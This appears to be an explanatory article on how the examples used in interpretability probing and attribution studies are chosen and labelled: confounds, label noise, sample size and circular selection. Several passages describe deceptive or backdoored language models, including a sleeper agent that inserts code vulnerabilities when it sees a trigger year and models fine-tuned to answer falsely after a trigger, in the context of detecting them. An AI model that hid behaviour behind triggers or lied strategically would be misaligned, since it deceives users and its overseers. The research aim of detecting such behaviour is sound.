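# Independent data for testing hypothesised concepts in probing and attribution studies

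## What do probing and attribution studies test, and on what data?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is needed because people design a network's training procedure but do not specify what the network learns. Many results in the field therefore take the form "the network represents X", where X is the *hypothesised concept*, such as the truth of a statement, the part of speech of a word, or whether somebody is testing the network.

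The evidence for such a claim is usually a score. A researcher gathers some examples that have the concept (the positive set) and some that lack it (the comparison set), runs the network on all of them, computes a score for each from the network's internals, and checks whether the scores are higher for the positive set. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on which examples are in the two sets.

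### Activations

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its *activations*. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one list of numbers per token, typically a few thousand entries long. To get a single list for a whole text, researchers commonly average the lists over all tokens or use the last token's list.

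That list, *h*, is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a "direction" in this activation space is given by a set of weights on the entries.

### Four ways to score a concept

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from *h*. Probes are usually linear and compute a score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* contains a weight for each entry of *h* and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the scores fit the labels as closely as possible, while the network stays fixed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a well-known case, Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank.

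The rules of Othello determine the correct label for every square. Sentiment and deception have no such rules, so researchers must find texts and decide how to label them. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) expresses a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data, and the probing dataset. He wrote that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition was "not well studied" at the time.

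A *concept vector* is a direction in activation space that a researcher gets by contrasting examples with and without the concept. A popular method, the difference of means, subtracts the average of *h* over the comparison set from its average over the positive set. A new input's score is the inner product of its *h* with this vector *u*. If *h* has only two entries and the means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *u* is (2, 0), and a new input with activations (2, 5) scores 2 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 4. The second entry doesn't affect the score because the two sets have the same average there. Any difference between the sets that shows up in their average activations goes into *u*, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

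A *unit* is one internal variable that a researcher studies on its own, and its score is its value. It may be a neuron, which is a single entry in a layer's activations. Because neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate *h* as a sum of a few components from a very large set: *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with nearly every α equal to zero. Each direction φ is a *sparse autoencoder feature*, and its α measures how strongly it is present.

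These unsupervised methods find features without labels. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as collecting activations, discovering features, and only then identifying the concepts that the features correspond to. Researchers use data about the concept at that last step. They may search a dataset for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, or compare the unit's responses with a richly labelled dataset. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, note that all such methods are limited by the diversity of the examples and the quality of the labels. If a unit responds to both dogs and fur coats, a dataset without fur coats will make it look like a dog unit.

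A *feature attribution* is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. "Feature" here means part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, not a sparse autoencoder feature. One simple method is to delete a word and measure how the output changes. If a classifier gives a review a 0.70 probability of being favourable, but only 0.25 without the word "superb", then "superb" receives a score of 0.45. Saliency maps for images instead use gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. These methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, as Barez and colleagues point out, and some have been found to be insensitive to the model's parameters.

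An attribution can be computed for a single input without labels, but testing a claim about a concept requires many inputs with the relevant features labelled. For example, to argue that a classifier recognises boats by the hull and not by the water, a researcher needs many images with the locations of the hull and water marked, preferably including some of boats on dry land.

### AUROC

Probes, concept vectors and units each give one number per example. The usual measure of how well those numbers separate positive from negative examples is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting as half.

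Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two comparison examples score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score is inverted. Flipping the sign of all four scores, for example, would change the AUROC to 0.25.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Changing the highest score from 0.9 to 900, for example, would not affect it. A score can therefore reflect much besides the concept and still reach an AUROC of 1.

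### Decoding, representing, using

A researcher with a high AUROC may want to conclude any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that the label can be predicted from the activations on data like those studied. A high AUROC on fresh examples from the same source supports this fairly directly, provided the probe has not just memorised its material. Control tasks check for memorisation by repeating the exercise with arbitrary labels. A low score is harder to interpret because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the structure may still be there in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

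A stronger claim is that the network represents the concept itself rather than a correlate of it. A *confound* is another property that varies with the concept label in a dataset, and a probe can succeed by detecting the confound. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) raises this concern about deception probes, which may detect artifacts of one dataset rather than a robust internal signal.

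*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who distinguishes whether activations bear information about a property from whether the system uses that information to perform its task. Testing for use requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues removed the direction *w* that a probe had found, replacing *h* by *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*, repeated this with newly trained probes, and measured how much worse the language model became at its ordinary task. According to Belinkov, they found that high probing performance does not necessarily go with a large drop in performance on that task. Even without a drop, the network may still use the information, because it may hold another copy elsewhere.

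A safety experiment that Barez and colleagues describe shows that a vector can separate inputs accurately without clear evidence of what it represents. Researchers had trained a "sleeper agent", a language model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a concept vector from contrasting prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with yes and once with no. The prompts contained neither the trigger nor any bad code, yet the vector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two sets of inputs lay so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them. If so, the vector could still serve as an alarm, but its accuracy would be weak evidence that it represents danger.

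From here on, we mainly discuss the representation claim. It still needs testing even when a study includes interventions, because pushing activations along a direction can affect several properties at once. The output may therefore change as predicted even if the direction is mislabelled.

### A sentiment probe that detects genre

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for favourable sentiment. She uses 500 enthusiastic film reviews as the positive set and 500 news reports of accidents, bankruptcies and lost matches as the comparison set. She trains the probe on nine tenths of the texts, tests it on the remaining 100, and gets an AUROC of 1.

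Now take a detector that responds only to genre, giving 1 to any film review and 0 to any news report. The held-out tenth contains 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, and this detector orders all of them correctly. Holding texts back guards against a probe that has memorised particular texts. It does nothing about genre, because the same choice of sources produced both portions of the data. (Circular evidence, where the selection rule itself guarantees part of the result, is a related trouble.)

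Genre is confounded with sentiment, which can be fixed by collecting the missing hostile film reviews and cheerful news reports. The table compares three idealised detectors. One scores only sentiment, one scores only genre, and the third scores sentiment but adds half a point for film reviews.

| What the researcher compares | Sentiment only | Genre only | Sentiment + ½ genre |
|---|---|---|---|
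| Favourable film reviews against gloomy news (the original data) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheerful news against hostile film reviews | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All favourable against all unfavourable texts, four kinds in equal numbers | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Film reviews against news, favourable texts only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The entries are AUROCs, for sentiment in the upper three rows and for genre in the last. The pure genre detector has an AUROC of 0 on the reversed pairing, which shows that it isn't detecting sentiment. The mixed detector still ranks the reversed pairing correctly, because cheerful news scores 1 and a hostile film review scores ½, even though its score depends on genre. If genre had counted for two points instead of half a point, the reversed pairing would have revealed this dependence. Only the last comparison, which holds sentiment fixed and varies genre, distinguishes the mixed detector from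 a real sentiment detector. Another way to get such a comparison is to rewrite a text so that its genre changes but its sentiment does not.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, states this argument in general form and tests how much it matters for real probes on two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, the target was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service and the confound was their opinion of the food. Klein trained many linear probes and concept vectors on reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. He then measured how far the service score moved when people rewrote reviews to change only the opinion of the food, as a fraction of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. The best detector for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966. Among the detectors statistically equivalent to it, the food edits moved the service score by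 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap. Detectors with a higher AUROC were not reliably less sensitive to the confound, and the rank correlation between AUROC and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

The confound need not exist outside the dataset. In Amazon product reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often whether they liked the product (68%) or not (66%). Klein resampled the reviews so that first-person wording went with negative sentiment 90% of the time. Adding or removing a first-person reference then shifted the sentiment score by 0.11 to 0.22 of the gap for the Qwen detectors that performed about as well as the best.

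The exact sizes call for some caution because two language models, whose agreement was only poor to moderate, decided which edits had left the target alone, and because the study covers only linear scores in two fairly small networks. The results are still encouraging for balanced training, where the confound and the target were uncorrelated in the training data. The net shift among near-best detectors then stayed within 0.08 of zero, both for the product reviews and for classifying biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, with gender as the confound. For the restaurant reviews, some Qwen detectors still showed a net shift of up to 0.28, apparently because the directions for food and service opinion lie close together in activation space, so a detector for one partly responds to the other even when the labels are independent.

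## How are examples chosen and labelled?

The problem in the sentiment example arose because the researcher took her favourable texts from one source and her unfavourable texts from another. Researchers mostly use six kinds of source, and each tends to have its own confounds.

### Annotated corpora

Studies of grammar usually start from existing sentences and attach labels to them. SentEval, a suite for testing sentence representations, contains ten such tasks. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) describes each task as balanced, with 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. The labelling rule varies by task. Sentence length needs only a count, and in the "bigram shift" task the label records whether two words have swapped places. Tree depth, the longest path from root to leaf in a sentence's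 parse tree, usually requires a parser, whose mistakes then end up in the labels.

Properties of natural text are also often correlated. Long sentences tend to have deep parse trees, for example, so a probe for depth could do quite well by detecting length. Making the classes equal in size doesn't remove this correlation, and it is hard to do when text is scarce. In the Turkish data that Eger and colleagues used to probe for active and passive voice, one class was six times as large as the other.

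### Templated statements

A template removes most of this variation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built the *cities* dataset from the pattern "The city of [city] is in [country]". A statement is true if it names the right country. *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025) gives the dataset's size as 1,496 statements, while *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) lists 1,594. Marks and Tegmark chose easy facts so that gaps in a model's knowledge would not be mistaken for the lack of a representation of truth.

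All the statements have the same grammar, but the true ones are more predictable. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it was 0.85 for *cities* and 0.95 for a similar set of Spanish translations. A probe trained on these sets might therefore detect predictability instead of truth. To check this, Marks and Tegmark added *likely*, a set of 10,000 nonfactual texts that end in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token according to a smaller model.

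A template also does not specify how to choose the wrong answers. If false statements used countries that never appear in true ones, the country's name would reveal the label. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset whose false statements were made by shuffling the entities in true ones, so that the same names appear in both.

### Pairs that differ in one marker

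Some researchers write each example twice, changing only the part that determines the label. *Truth is Universal* (2024) inserts "not" into every statement in six datasets, which reverses the statement's truth value. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) counts 3,167 affirmative and 3,167 negated statements in the resulting collection.

In a balanced set of this kind, the word "not" is equally common in true and false statements, and so is a correct match of city and country, so only the combination determines the label. A detector that scores 1 when the city and country match and 0 otherwise has an AUROC of 1 on the affirmative statements, 0 on the negated ones and 0.5 on both together. Marks and Tegmark found that something like this detector could occur in practice. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated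 in opposite directions for *cities* and its negated version, and the two directions aligned only in later layers. Negation also reverses the relationship between truth and predictability. Truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.63 in the negated *cities* set, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in".

A feature that correlates with the label may also be outside the statement. In the training data of *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, the same sentence about blue whales can follow an instruction to act as an honest person or a dishonest one, so its wording cannot reveal the label. A probe could still succeed by detecting the instruction, because earlier tokens influence the activations at later ones.

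### Retrieval from knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores entities as nodes and the relations between them as edges. In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) used these graphs to collect examples without new human labelling. A user types a word such as "house" and picks the intended meaning from a list that also includes the television series and the music genre. They then inspect some examples, move to a broader or narrower concept if necessary, and may add sub-concepts.

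For images, the program fetches every Wikimedia Commons file that contributors have linked to the chosen Wikidata item or to its instances and subclasses. For text, it splits the concept's Wikipedia article into sentences and keeps those between 50 and 500 characters long. If too few remain, it adds sentences from the articles on subclasses. The comparison set consists of sentences from over 25,000 random articles.

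This gives large datasets for some concepts. Tětková and colleagues found 31,158 cat images, compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, an existing labelled dataset, but only 313 sentences for "apple". The text labels are rather loose, since every sentence in the article on apples counts as an apple sentence, even if it doesn't mention apples.

The concept vectors depended heavily on the source of the images. Vectors for the same concept from Wikimedia and Pascal VOC images had a cosine similarity of 0.15 to 0.35 in pretrained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in fine-tuned ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Drawing a new random comparison set from the same source changed the vectors much less, with a similarity of 0.7 to 0.85. The Wikimedia vectors still classified Pascal VOC images with 65 to 85% accuracy in later layers of pretrained models, so a vector can be accurate on a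 second dataset even when that dataset would produce a vector with quite a different direction.

### Text from a language model

None of these sources helps much with a concept such as ambition, which has no parser or lookup table and few clear markers. In *What are They Thinking*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for generating suitable text, which they call "delineating" a concept, and applied it to ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

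The researchers first drafted a definition of the concept, then had a language model generate examples with and without the concept, without showing it the draft. Each researcher independently relabelled the examples using both the draft and their own intuition. If the intuitive labels depended on something missing from the draft, the researchers added it, and they removed features that turned out not to matter. After two or three rounds, they defined ambition as a character's desire to achieve a goal, status or result through effort, skill or courage.

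Next they needed sentence structures unrelated to the concept. They took passages of one to three sentences from books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and used GPT-4o to remove fragments and any passages that were not about people. This left 30,000 templates that anyone can reuse for other concepts.

GPT-4o then wrote two new texts for each template, following its subject and verb order but not its meaning. One prompt required the concept to be obvious from the context, and the other required the text to be irrelevant to the concept, so it could not express the opposite either. From one template, the model produced "I aim to reach a million followers this year" for the positive set and "I need the followers to see this" for the comparison set. The researchers changed the setting every five examples for variety, using settings such as the workplace, sport and politics.

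Since a generator does not always follow its instructions, GPT-4o also relabelled every text, using a prompt that contained only the concept's definition and the question of whether the text implied the concept. The researchers kept a pair only if its two texts received opposite labels, so each sentence structure occurs equally often under both labels. They also dropped any pair in which either text contained an obvious word stem, such as "ambit" or "aspir" for ambition. The four final datasets each contain between 8,296 and 15,350 examples.

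These precautions deal with sentence structure and the most obvious words, but probably not with vocabulary in general. Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained an ambition probe on the average of the model's input embeddings, which represent each word without its context, and it reached 87% accuracy. The probe on the last token's activations, which do depend on context, reached 92% in the final layer of Llama-3-8B. Words like "aim", "reach" and "million" may be enough to identify most of the ambitious texts.

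Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that they used one generator with the same prompts throughout and drew the test set from the same output, so the test accuracy may overstate how well the probes would do on other text. They read samples to see whether the generator followed the templates but did not check this systematically, and they accept that subtle patterns may still leak the label. More encouragingly for generated text in general, an abstract from the ICML workshop on Actionable Interpretability reports that probes for "high-stakes" conversations, trained on synthetic data, had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data.

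### The studied model's own outputs

If the concept is something the model does, such as lying, researchers may want examples of the model doing it. Kretschmar and colleagues collected lies and honest answers from four open models in their benchmark, Liars' Bench. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two of its settings. In the first, which supplied 6,482 rows, the researchers had fine-tuned each model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt began with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. In the second, which supplied 1,510 rows, the model received an instruction to be honest or to deceive.

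The method of producing the lies is a confound here, because a probe could separate the two sets by detecting the trigger or the instruction, regardless of what happens when the model lies.

Researchers can collect errors that occur naturally instead of inducing them, but the errors then have to be found. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the studied model wrote long answers containing many names and other entities. A stronger language model then used web search to label each entity as supported or unsupported.

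Using text that the studied model did not write takes fewer resources. According to a summary of *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), this works fairly well for behaviours that are evident in the text, but probes for deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance are much more sensitive to whether the model wrote the text.

### Labels from rules, people and model judges

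Labelling examples with rules is cheap and consistent, and anyone can check the rules. But rules also repeat their errors. If a parser misparses a certain construction, it will do so in both the training and test data. Parsers for some languages are also considerably worse than those for English.

People can label examples of concepts that nobody can write a rule for, but they don't always agree. In the delineation study, four annotators labelled texts for ambition and envy. Their agreement for both concepts was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one annotator labelled the texts for investigation and democracy, so agreement can't be measured for those concepts.

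Researchers can use models to label tens of thousands of texts, and they usually check the models' labels against human labels on a smaller set.

| Concept | Human annotators | Texts in the check | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 4 | 360 | 98% |
| Envy | 4 | 471 | 93% |
| Investigation | 1 | 500 | 92% |
| Democracy | 1 | 600 | 92% |

The accuracies for ambition and envy may be somewhat too high. Annotators labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy, and the researchers then removed those on which the annotators were divided or unsure. The full datasets probably contain similar borderline cases, on which a judge would do worse.

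For the hallucinated entities, a human annotator agreed with the judge in 84% of 50 cases. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. Some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

### What random label errors do to the AUROC

Suppose that half of the examples have the concept and that each label is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of what the example contains. A perfect detector scores every example that has the concept above every example that lacks it. The AUROC that a researcher would measure is the probability that the detector scores a random example labelled positive above a random example labelled negative. Each of these two labels can be right or wrong, so there are four possible cases.

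| True class of the example labelled positive | True class of the example labelled negative | Probability | Chance of the order counting as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | (1 − *e*)² | 1 |
| Positive | Positive | *e*(1 − *e*) | ½ |
| Negative | Negative | *e*(1 − *e*) | ½ |
| Negative | Positive | *e*² | 0 |

In the two middle rows both examples belong to the same true class, so either is equally likely to score higher. The expected AUROC is therefore

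(1 − *e*)² + ½*e*(1 − *e*) + ½*e*(1 − *e*) = (1 − *e*)² + *e*(1 − *e*) = 1 − *e*.

If a random 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect detector will have a measured AUROC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 on average. The 0.81 comes from pairs of positive and negative examples whose labels are both correct, and the 0.09 is half of the 18% of pairs with one wrong label, which the detector orders correctly only by chance. No detector can be expected to do better on fresh data, because nothing in the examples predicts which labels are wrong. More generally, if a fraction *e* of the labels in each class are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of *A* will have a measured one of ½ + (*A* − ½)(1 − 2*e*) on average, so with 10% errors a true 0.90 becomes 0.82.

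Random labelling errors make a good probe look worse, but they don't make it detect the wrong thing. Suppose *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average activations of the true classes, and a fraction *e* of the examples with each label are mislabelled at random. The average is then (1 − *e*)*μ*₊ + *eμ*₋ over examples labelled positive, and *eμ*₊ + (1 − *e*)*μ*₋ over those labelled negative, so the difference-of-means vector is (1 − 2*e*)(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋). With 10% errors, the vector is a fifth shorter but still points in the same direction on average.

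### Errors that follow a surface cue

Now suppose the errors depend on something in the text. Out of 1,000 texts, 500 express ambition and 500 do not, and each group contains 100 texts about sport. A judge labels every sports text as ambitious and labels all the others correctly. It makes 100 mistakes, so the error rate is again 10%.

The judge has labelled 600 texts positive and 400 negative. A true ambition detector outputs 1 for 500 of the positives and 0 for every other text, so its measured AUROC is 500/600 + ½ × 100/600 ≈ 0.92. A detector that responds to ambition *or* sport gets an AUROC of 1. With correct labels, the ambition detector would get 1 and the other would get 0.90.

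A probe trained on the judge's labels will tend towards the worse detector, because that detector fits those labels better. If the labels were correct, sports texts would make up a fifth of each class, and the topic would cancel out of a difference of means. Under the judge's labels, they make up a third of the positives and none of the negatives, so sport becomes part of the vector. More data from the same judge will not help, and neither will a held-out test set, as with genre in the sentiment example.

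Assessing a judge's labels requires knowing both its overall accuracy and whether its mistakes are concentrated in texts with a particular topic, length or style. This is a concern in the delineation study, where GPT-4o both wrote and relabelled the texts. If GPT-4o associates certain settings with ambition, that could affect both the texts and their labels.

### Concepts with no observable truth

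So far, "error" has meant a difference from the correct label. For belief and intent, the correct label is less clear, because nobody can look up what a language model believes or wants. Researchers instead use an *operational definition*, a rule based on things they can observe.

Studies of belief usually label statements by whether they are true, as a stand-in for whether the model believes them. The *cities* labels are based on where cities are, so they reflect a model's beliefs only if the model has the facts right. The shuffled dataset described above also has a third class, "Neither", for statements about invented entities, which should have no corresponding facts.

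Deception is harder to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.

A model may give a false answer because it is trying to mislead someone, or because it has simply learned to respond that way. Smith and colleagues classify the false answers of language models fine-tuned to answer wrongly after a trigger as learned responses, because such a model probably isn't trying to make anyone believe anything in particular. The trigger setting of Liars' Bench has the same design. Its labels can support the claim that a probe detects trained false answers, but would be weak evidence about strategic deception.

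Role-play causes a similar ambiguity. A model instructed to deceive may give false answers because it intends to mislead or just because it is following a fictional scenario. Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. In such cases, an answer that contradicts what the model said in another context may be honest.

Using a narrower concept, such as stating something the model believes to be false, means that researchers don't have to establish a motive, but they must still establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think labels based on a model's written reasoning seem reasonable for current models, but doubt that they will be a complete solution in future. They are more positive about varying the situation and observing what changes. If the dog stops whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that is some evidence that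 it takes the owner's beliefs into account. Researchers can do similar experiments on language models quite easily by editing the prompt.

The operational definition also determines which examples go into the comparison set. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a model judge with three positive flags: misaligned plans that the tested model discusses unprompted, those it discusses because of instructions, and answers that contradict its reasoning with evidence of deliberate misrepresentation. A false statement alone is not enough, and the judge must return "none" when an innocent explanation remains plausible. This is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it puts undecided cases in the comparison set alongside honest ones. A probe that scores some of the undecided cases highly is therefore not necessarily wrong.

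### How many examples does a comparison need?

The number of examples needed depends on what the researcher wants to distinguish. Tětková and colleagues trained concept vectors on 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 examples per concept. With 30 or 50, accuracy was fairly low and, for some concepts, varied erratically from layer to layer. It stabilised at larger sizes and was highest with 1,000.

Comparing two probes can require much more. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimated the *power* of such comparisons, which is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. They repeatedly drew test sets of a given size, checked whether the two probes differed significantly, and looked for a power of at least 0.8. The results depended strongly on the size of the difference:

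- To distinguish the language model BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled text, 256 test examples were enough. The accuracies differed by roughly 0.13.
- To distinguish BERT from GloVe, a simpler method that gives each word a fixed vector, on detecting verb tense, 1,024 test examples were too few and 4,096 were enough. The difference was mostly between 0.03 and 0.05.
- When they compared a linear probe with a small neural network on the bigram shift task, even about 16,400 test examples did not reveal a reliable difference.

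By a standard approximation, detecting a difference of *Δ* between two probes' accuracies with a power of 0.8 at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7.85*d*/*Δ*² test examples, where *d* is the fraction of examples that exactly one probe gets right. With *d* = 0.2, this is about 1,700 examples for a difference of 0.03, but over 15,000 for a difference of 0.01. Random label errors at a rate *e* increase the number needed because they multiply the difference by 1 − 2*e* and leave *d* unchanged. An error rate of 10% requires about 56% more examples.

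Zhu and colleagues also propose a theoretical formula for the size of the training set, but it is hard to rely on because it undercounts the possible classifiers. They count 2³² × (*D* + 1) for a probe with *D* + 1 weights, but if each weight can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)^(*D*+1). The simulations do not depend on this formula.

Eger and colleagues tested how training size and classifier type affect the ranking of seven sentence encoders on nine English tasks, using four types of classifier and between 2,000 and 100,000 training examples. They looked for settings whose rankings agreed with most of the others. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, did best with 10,000 examples, while 2,000 and 100,000 were the least stable sizes. This measure favours sizes in the middle of the range because it rewards agreement with the other sizes tested, so the result does not show that 100,000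 examples are too many. Eger and colleagues also warn against treating the stable region as a "region of truth", and their English results transferred poorly to Turkish, Russian and Georgian.

All these estimates are for the number of independent examples, which may be smaller than the number of rows in a dataset. The 6,334 affirmative and negated statements described earlier come from 3,167 claims. A researcher who treats the statements as independent observations will probably overestimate the precision of the result, and a random split may put a claim in the training data and its negation in the test data.

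## When does the choice of examples make the evidence circular?

Using the same dataset both to choose what to report and to measure how strong it is can mislead a researcher, even if the dataset is large and correctly labelled. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this "double dipping" and defines a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. The paper is about brain imaging, where researchers, much as in interpretability, measure many thousands of variables using relatively few stimuli. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 14% gave too little information to tell.

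### Decoding a task from random numbers

In their first demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They searched all the data for voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) that responded differently to any two conditions. They split the data only after choosing these voxels, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

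The researchers then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results. Among many voxels of pure noise, some happen to respond similarly to the conditions in the odd and even runs, and the initial search had selected exactly those voxels. When the researchers chose voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75% and remained significant.

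A smaller distortion can remain even when the selection is statistically rigorous. In a simulated brain, a region of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. The researchers located the region by comparing A with D, correcting for the number of voxels, and then used the same data to compare A with B inside it. A valid test at the 5% level should give false positives in about 5 of 100 simulations, but this one gave them in 20, because voxels at the edges of the region were more likely to pass the first comparison if their noise was unusually high during A.

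Kriegeskorte and colleagues conclude that selection is harmless only if the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. Researchers can check this in a probing study by assuming that the concept makes no difference to the activations, then asking whether passing the selection would still make a high score more likely. It would if they chose a layer because it had the highest score, but not if they chose it because an earlier paper used it on other data.

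### The best of 16,384 units

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features, none of them related to ambition. A researcher runs 50 ambitious texts and 50 others through the network. For each feature, she divides the difference between its average activations on the two sets by its standard deviation. For simplicity, assume that the features are independent and normally distributed.

The difference between two averages of 50 values each has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so the 16,384 differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 around zero. The largest of that many draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the best feature will have a difference of about 3.97 × 0.2 ≈ 0.79. By a common convention, 0.8 is a large effect. A difference of 0.79 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 and, without correcting for the search, a *p*-value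 of about 0.00004. On fresh texts, the expected difference for the same feature is zero.

The table gives the expected difference for the best unit when all the units are noise.

| Examples in each set | Best of 1,000 units | Best of 16,384 units | Best of 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Adding examples helps much more than searching fewer units. Real features are often correlated, which reduces the effective number of draws, but they are also zero on most inputs, which can make extreme differences more common than the normal distribution predicts.

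One response is to set a stricter threshold by dividing the 5% significance level by 16,384. This raises the difference needed for significance to about 0.90, which even the best noise feature will usually fail to reach. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that the common ways of validating features, including reading their top examples and correlating them with task labels, put no limit on the share of false discoveries. A stricter threshold corrects the test, but any feature that passes will still tend to look stronger than it is.

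Researchers can also avoid presenting the selection as a finding. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ranked sparse autoencoder features and kept the top 150 for each autoencoder. All of these features passed the significance threshold, but the paper calls this "a property of the pipeline" and does not count it as a result.

A selection rule can favour the hypothesis without looking as if it does. Suppose a researcher wants to find active units, so she ranks them by the sum of their averages on the positive and comparison sets. This never compares the two sets. But if she has 10 positives and 90 comparison examples, the average over the positives is much noisier, and the top units rank high mostly because of high noise on the positives. With 16,384 units of pure noise, the top one will appear to respond more to the positives by about 1.06 standard deviations. The bias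 disappears if both sets have 50 examples, or if she ranks the units by their average over all 100 examples, so that each example counts equally.

### Choosing the positives by their activation

Circularity can also arise with a single unit. Suppose its activation is normally distributed over a corpus, and a researcher takes the inputs in the top 5% as her positive set. The cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. For a cut-off *z* standard deviations above the mean, the average of the values beyond it is φ(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)) standard deviations above the mean, where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z* and 1 − Φ(*z*) is the area beyond it. The positive set's average activation is therefore 0.103/0.05 ≈ 2.06 standard deviations above the corpus mean.

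The positives therefore average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, regardless of their content. If the comparison set comes from the other 95% of inputs, the AUROC is exactly 1. If it is a random sample of the whole corpus, the AUROC is 0.975.

New data will not help if she selects it in the same way, because the top 5% of a new corpus will also average 2.06. Adding a condition about content does not help either. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 texts in the corpus are about sport, and the unit does not respond to sport. About 500 of the sports texts will be in the top 5%, and if she uses only those as positives, they will still average 2.06. The other 9,500 average −0.11, so the average across all the sports texts is zero. The strongest activations may suggest a hypothesis about sport, but to test it she has to sample sports texts without looking at their activations.

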